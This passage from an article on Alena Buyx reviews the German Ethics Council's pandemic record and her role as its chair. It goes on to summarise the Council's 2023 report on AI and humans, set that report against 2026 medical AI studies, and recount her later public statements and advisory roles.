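The Ethics Council Act does not forbid this, since it excludes only members of governments and parliaments, and Buyx's Council profile lists the post. But the German Ethics Council names membership in expert committees as a possible source of conflicts of interest. Depending on the case, a member may have to give up a leading role on a topic, abstain or stay out of the work. The chair and vice-chairs examine such conflicts, which is awkward when the conflict involves the chair, although they can refer a case to the full Council.

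Improper favours are less of a worry than the possibility that someone who helps prepare the government's pandemic advice may find it harder to criticise the result. The 2022 Opinion is some evidence against this, because Buyx presented its criticism of missing data while she sat on the board. However, other members led the drafting, and the Council had finished the text by late January 2022, only weeks after she joined.

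### Criticism and replies

The Council's change of position on compulsory vaccination is the most serious problem in its pandemic record. In November 2020 it joined in ruling out a general mandate, and it confirmed this in February 2021. By December 2021, 13 of its 24 members wanted one. The Council explained that the facts had changed: more contagious variants had raised the vaccination rate needed, immunity faded, and too few people had come forward to be vaccinated.

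This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. By then, billions of doses had also shown that serious side effects were rare, which nobody could have known in November 2020. But the 2020 paper had based its rejection of a mandate on the principle of consent, which a new variant does not change. In December 2021 the Council wrote that a mandate had seemed "neither necessary nor ethically reasonable at the time", which makes the first position sound more provisional than it was. The Council listed the loss of trust after such a reversal among the arguments against a mandate, but also included the counterargument that openly reconsidering a decision can strengthen trust.

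The Council's record on children is mixed. In an interview published by idw, a German science news service, a Council member recalled that the Council had recommended a more differentiated approach than blanket school closures, so that children would not be completely isolated. But the Council had judged the first wave of measures, which included closing schools, to be justified overall. Two years later, it published a detailed account of what young people had lost. The same member regretted that this account received less attention than the Council had hoped because of Russia's attack on Ukraine.

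Buyx said in 2022 that different forms of vulnerability had been seen too late and not clearly enough, according to *Ethikrat fordert umfassendere Strategien für Gesundheitskrisen*. Her remark was not aimed at anyone in particular, so it could apply to the Council as well as the politicians it advised. At a press conference, she recalled that the pandemic had often required quick thinking and decisions, and that the Council too had done much of its work ad hoc. She called for a critical review of how Germany had handled the crisis and for a better way of dealing with mistakes.

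Opinions of her role differ sharply. In 2021 the foundation Deutsche Nationalstiftung awarded her its National Prize for her commitment to social cohesion during the pandemic. When she received the Federal Cross of Merit in 2024, the *Berliner Zeitung* ran an article on 2 October headlined "Bundesverdienstkreuz für die Corona-Expertin, die keine war" ("Federal Cross of Merit for the corona expert who was not one"). Buyx is neither a virologist nor an epidemiologist, and the Council's task was to weigh competing goods. But the case for a general vaccination mandate rested heavily on forecasts about variants and immunity, for which an ethicist has to rely on other people's expertise.

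### Departure

Buyx left the Council in April 2024 after two terms, the legal maximum. The federal government named its candidates for the next Council six months late, and the Council had only four members until October. In November 2024 the new Council elected Helmut Frister, a law professor who had been a member since 2020, to succeed her as chair.

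## The Council's 2023 report on AI and Buyx's public statements since

The Council wrote about data and robots before it wrote about AI as a whole. In 2017 it published an Opinion on big data and health with "data sovereignty" as its goal, meaning that people should be able to responsibly shape how others use information about them. In 2020 it published "Robotics for Good Care", on robots in nursing, the field the GARMI engineers were working in.

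In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) for a multidisciplinary study of the relationship between humans and machines. The Council published its report, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), on 20 March 2023, and an English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), followed later. The philosopher Judith Simon chaired the working group and Julian Nida-Rümelin was its vice-chair, according to a Council press release (2023).

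As chair of the Council, Buyx introduced the Opinion to the press and announced its main result. She also presented the medicine chapter, which cites her 2019 paper on robot therapists. Simon and Nida-Rümelin presented the rest.

The Council had finished its substantive work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Opinion mentions the chatbot but doesn't examine it in any detail.

### Widening or narrowing what people can do

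For every application, the Council asks whether handing a task to a machine widens or narrows human "authorship." By authorship it means that people originate what they do and can guide their actions by principles they have set themselves.

The answer can differ from person to person. Software that lets a welfare officer decide faster may deprive the applicant of the chance to explain her situation in a conversation. The loss can also be unintended, because people come to depend on a tool or trust its output too readily. Psychologists call this excessive trust "automation bias". An official who formally makes the final decision may still approve whatever the software recommends.

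In the press release, Buyx summarized the Council's position as "AI must not be used to replace people." Taken literally, this is stricter than the Opinion. The Council did not object to software that takes over a small task, such as drilling vocabulary. It rejected complete replacement where the purpose of an activity depends on people meeting each other, as in medicine and teaching. Buyx told journalists that the rule sounded simple but was not trivial, because everything depended on how much the machine replaced and whom this affected.

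The Council bases its argument about responsibility on a narrow definition of action, in which one must pursue a purpose, intend what one does and control it. It holds that machines have no intentions of their own and so do not act, however much they change the world. Only someone who can act can bear moral responsibility. If machines could bear it, one would have to treat them as persons, which the Council considered inappropriate then and for the foreseeable future. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who build, buy and use the system, and with their institutions.

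The Council therefore demands that a person at the end of any technical process have the power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision.

### Medicine

In the medicine chapter, the Council sorts applications by how much of a clinician's work they take over. Breast cancer screening is its main example of a narrow replacement.

Doctors in Germany diagnose about 71,400 new cases of breast cancer a year, and survival depends heavily on finding the tumour early. Radiologists examine X-ray images of the breast for suspicious spots. Early software for this task failed because it raised too many false alarms. In studies the Council cites, neural networks trained on very large sets of images reduced false alarms by 5.7 per cent in the United States and 1.2 per cent in Britain. Commercial programs now score how suspicious each image looks, which helps radiologists get through large amounts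 of data more quickly.

An early diagnosis gives the patient more treatment options, because surgeons can use some treatments only before the cancer has spread. The radiologist does less monotonous work and, ideally, has more time to explain findings in person.

But a radiologist who seldom reads images without software will slowly lose the skill, and become less able to notice the software's mistakes and more inclined to follow it. The software also makes different mistakes from humans, and missing one can be fatal.

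The Council thought better design could help. Its report describes a hospital device that looks for bleeding in the brain and gives only a "yes" or "no". A doctor cannot tell from a "yes" how certain the result is, where the bleeding is or what might have caused it. The Council wanted such devices to give probabilities, locations and comparable cases so that doctors can check the result, which their duty of care requires them to do themselves.

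The Council used an example from anaesthesia to show that one cannot always draw a firm line between helping with a job and taking it over. An algorithm that calculates a patient's risk of dying during an operation gives the anaesthetist an early warning. A later version might adjust the anaesthetic by itself, leaving the anaesthetist mainly with the conversations before and after surgery. The Council did not say how likely this was.

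Replacement had gone furthest in psychotherapy, because anyone could download a therapy chatbot and use it without a clinician. The Council shared many of the hopes and worries expressed in the 2019 paper. It added that some users might think a human therapist was answering them, and that underserved patients might feel fobbed off with second-class care. Most of these chatbots advised suicidal users to ring a crisis line but were not connected to emergency services, so the referral problem that Fiske and colleagues had described four years earlier was still unsolved.

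The Council made nine recommendations for medicine. It said that if careful studies show an AI application is better than conventional treatment, every patient group that could benefit must have access to it, and medical schools should quickly teach its use. It also said that replacing doctors completely would endanger patients and that a staff shortage does not justify it.

The Council called for strict data protection but also criticised rules that obstruct useful research. Until June 2022, for example, Bavarian law barred hospitals from letting patient data leave their premises.

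### Two medical results from 2026

In 2023 the Council described AI for breast cancer diagnosis as still under development. Much better evidence arrived in January 2026, when *The Lancet* published a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent (ecancer, January 2026).

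This is the kind of proof the Council had asked for, and under its recommendation there is now a strong case for offering such screening to all eligible women. The trial didn't test screening without radiologists, since they took part in both groups. These figures also don't show whether radiologists keep their skills after ten years with the software, or whether they spend the time they save talking to patients.

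The other result is more awkward for the Council. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

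Getting from the first question to a diagnosis is a much larger part of a doctor's job than scoring an X-ray. In 2023 the Council said that completely replacing a clinician was still largely fictional outside a few areas. It also relied on doctors to check whether the machine's suggestions were plausible. A doctor can still catch a gross error, such as a mixed-up file. But a doctor who would get about a third of such cases right has little basis for overruling a system that gets more than four fifths right, and could make the result worse by doing so.

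However, these were simulations, so nobody had to examine a frightened patient, find out which treatments she was willing to endure, or answer to her family when something went wrong. The Council gave reasons of this kind for keeping doctors, and the study does not refute them.

The two results expose a tension between the Council's recommendations. If a trial with real patients found that the system did better alone than with a doctor checking it, patients should have access to the better method, but a doctor would still have to remain in charge. The doctor could meet both demands by explaining the diagnosis, planning the treatment with the patient and taking responsibility for it, without redoing the system's work, though this would be a different job from the one the Council described in 2023.

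### Schools, platforms and public offices

The Council assessed AI in schools by whether it helps pupils learn to form their own judgement. A tutoring program that adapts exercises to a pupil's mistakes can help with this, and AI can also remove language barriers or help pupils with disabilities take part. The Council rejected replacing teachers completely, for much the same reason it rejected replacing doctors completely. All members considered it unjustifiable to use current technology to measure pupils' attention and emotions with cameras and microphones. Some would reconsider if researchers could show that it improved learning without intolerable intrusion, while others wanted a ban.

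The chapter on public communication deals mainly with social media. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they have an interest in keeping users online. Algorithms that select posts for this purpose tend to spread content that provokes strong emotions. The Council admitted that researchers did not yet know how large the political effects were. It also warned that regulation may lead platforms to delete lawful posts for fear of legal penalties. It wanted independent researchers to have access to platform data and users to be able to switch off personalised selection. It also suggested considering a public European alternative, perhaps run by a foundation at arm's length from the state.

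In public administration, a wrong prediction can lead to someone losing a benefit or being visited by the police. The Council cites an Austrian system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, which critics said put savings before people's needs. At the press conference, Simon said that even an accurate forecast does not settle an individual case, because if software predicts with 99 per cent certainty that a person will commit a crime, nobody can know whether that person is the one in a hundred who won't.

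The Council's most inventive proposal here was to examine requiring officials to give reasons when they follow the software's advice. Officials usually have to justify only decisions that depart from it, which makes agreeing easier. The change would address this cause of automation bias, though busy offices could soon start using a standard paragraph instead of explaining each decision.

### Does responsibility depend on understanding?

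The Council's 2023 account of responsibility assumes that machines do not understand or intend anything. Functionalists reject this philosophical position. They define a mental state by what it does, so they think a computer could have one if its internal states played the right role.

The Council replied to this objection by arguing that experience has a felt quality that outward behaviour doesn't reveal, and that human reason is bound up with having a body and living among other people. It also used John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. The Council concluded that the knowledge of Chinese belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

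That conclusion fits a rule book but fits machine learning badly. The Council's own technical chapter explains that a trained system develops strategies which even experts with full access to its code usually cannot follow. Engineers can build a translation system without knowing Chinese. When they do, the Council's answer fails, and a functionalist will say that the whole system understands. The argument from felt experience has a similar weakness, because if behaviour cannot show that a machine has experiences, it cannot rule them out either.

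In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) argues more broadly that inherited concepts such as autonomy and morality are increasingly inadequate for dealing with autonomous agents and may need new definitions.

The best reply is that the practical rule doesn't depend on the theory of mind. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can explain what happened, pay compensation and, if necessary, lose a licence. A hospital that could blame its software would have less reason to choose it carefully. Both points hold even if the software understands a great deal. This is a good defence of the recommendation that a human being must answer for each decision, but not of the Council's own argument for it, which ties responsibility to intention and accepts that a machine capable of action could be responsible.

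Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, asked whether there could be a strong machine intelligence equal to human intelligence, and whether future machines could act with full intention. She answered no to both and left the longer explanation to Nida-Rümelin. The summary of the report she was presenting is more cautious, calling it "questionable" whether complex machines could ever reason as people do.

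### Buyx's own statements, 2023 to 2026

Most of what Buyx said about AI in March 2023 was on the Council's behalf, but her wording on therapy chatbots was slightly more cautious than the Opinion's. According to the full text, AI already largely or completely replaces therapists in some settings, while Buyx told journalists that such systems "at least suggest" this replacement. The difference matters to patients because an app can seem like a therapist without doing the work of one.

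In January 2024, Buyx repeated the Council's main message on *Die Schule brennt*, an education podcast from the broadcaster SWR, where she discussed how schools were coping with AI. MCML, the Munich machine-learning centre to which she belongs, quotes her as saying that "AI must not replace humans". At the re:publica conference in Berlin that year, she joined a panel on whether data protection and data use are irreconcilable. When she presented the medicine chapter in 2023, she had said that one of its aims was to reconcile patients' privacy with intensive use of data for research.

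In January 2025, Buyx appeared in *Mein Mann lebt als KI weiter* ("My husband lives on as an AI"), a documentary by the public broadcaster ARD, and discussed the moral questions that arise when AI imitates people in intimate life. The issue with therapy chatbots becomes more personal here, since a bereaved user may become attached to a program that imitates someone who has died. The Council stated in 2023 that software may simulate empathy but is not a "personal counterpart".

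By September 2026 Buyx was also speaking about loss of control over AI. The news report *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes her as worried by the global AI race. She said scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years.

This is a larger concern than those in the Council's 2023 recommendations, which called for effective human control over particular applications, protection against misuse and less dependence on a few suppliers of digital infrastructure. Her warning is still compatible with her "no" at the press conference, because a system could escape control without intending anything in the Council's sense. The Council had also noted that even if machines do not act, they can strongly affect what people are able to do.

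The organisers announced Buyx as a speaker at *Bestimmt KI über den Wert von Leben?* ("Does AI determine the value of life?"), a 2036 – Gesund mit KI event in Munich on 7 October 2026, with the gynaecologist Christoph Hübener and the palliative physician Johanna Anneser. The topic was how much decision-making power AI should have in medicine.

### Roles since 2024

Buyx has continued to advise the federal government since leaving the Ethics Council. She has been a member of its Expert Council on Health and Resilience since 2024, according to TUM's profile of her. In October 2024 the Bertelsmann Foundation, a private foundation active in social policy, appointed her a curator, a role that involves contributing to its strategy.

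Since September 2025, Buyx has co-hosted *NANO Talk*, the discussion format of the science programme *nano* on the public channel 3sat, MCML reports. She alternates with the journalist Stephanie Rohde, and they succeeded the long-serving science presenter Gert Scobel. The programme covers subjects from AI to nutrition. One of her first guests was the AI researcher Björn Ommer, whom she interviewed that month about what AI essentially is.
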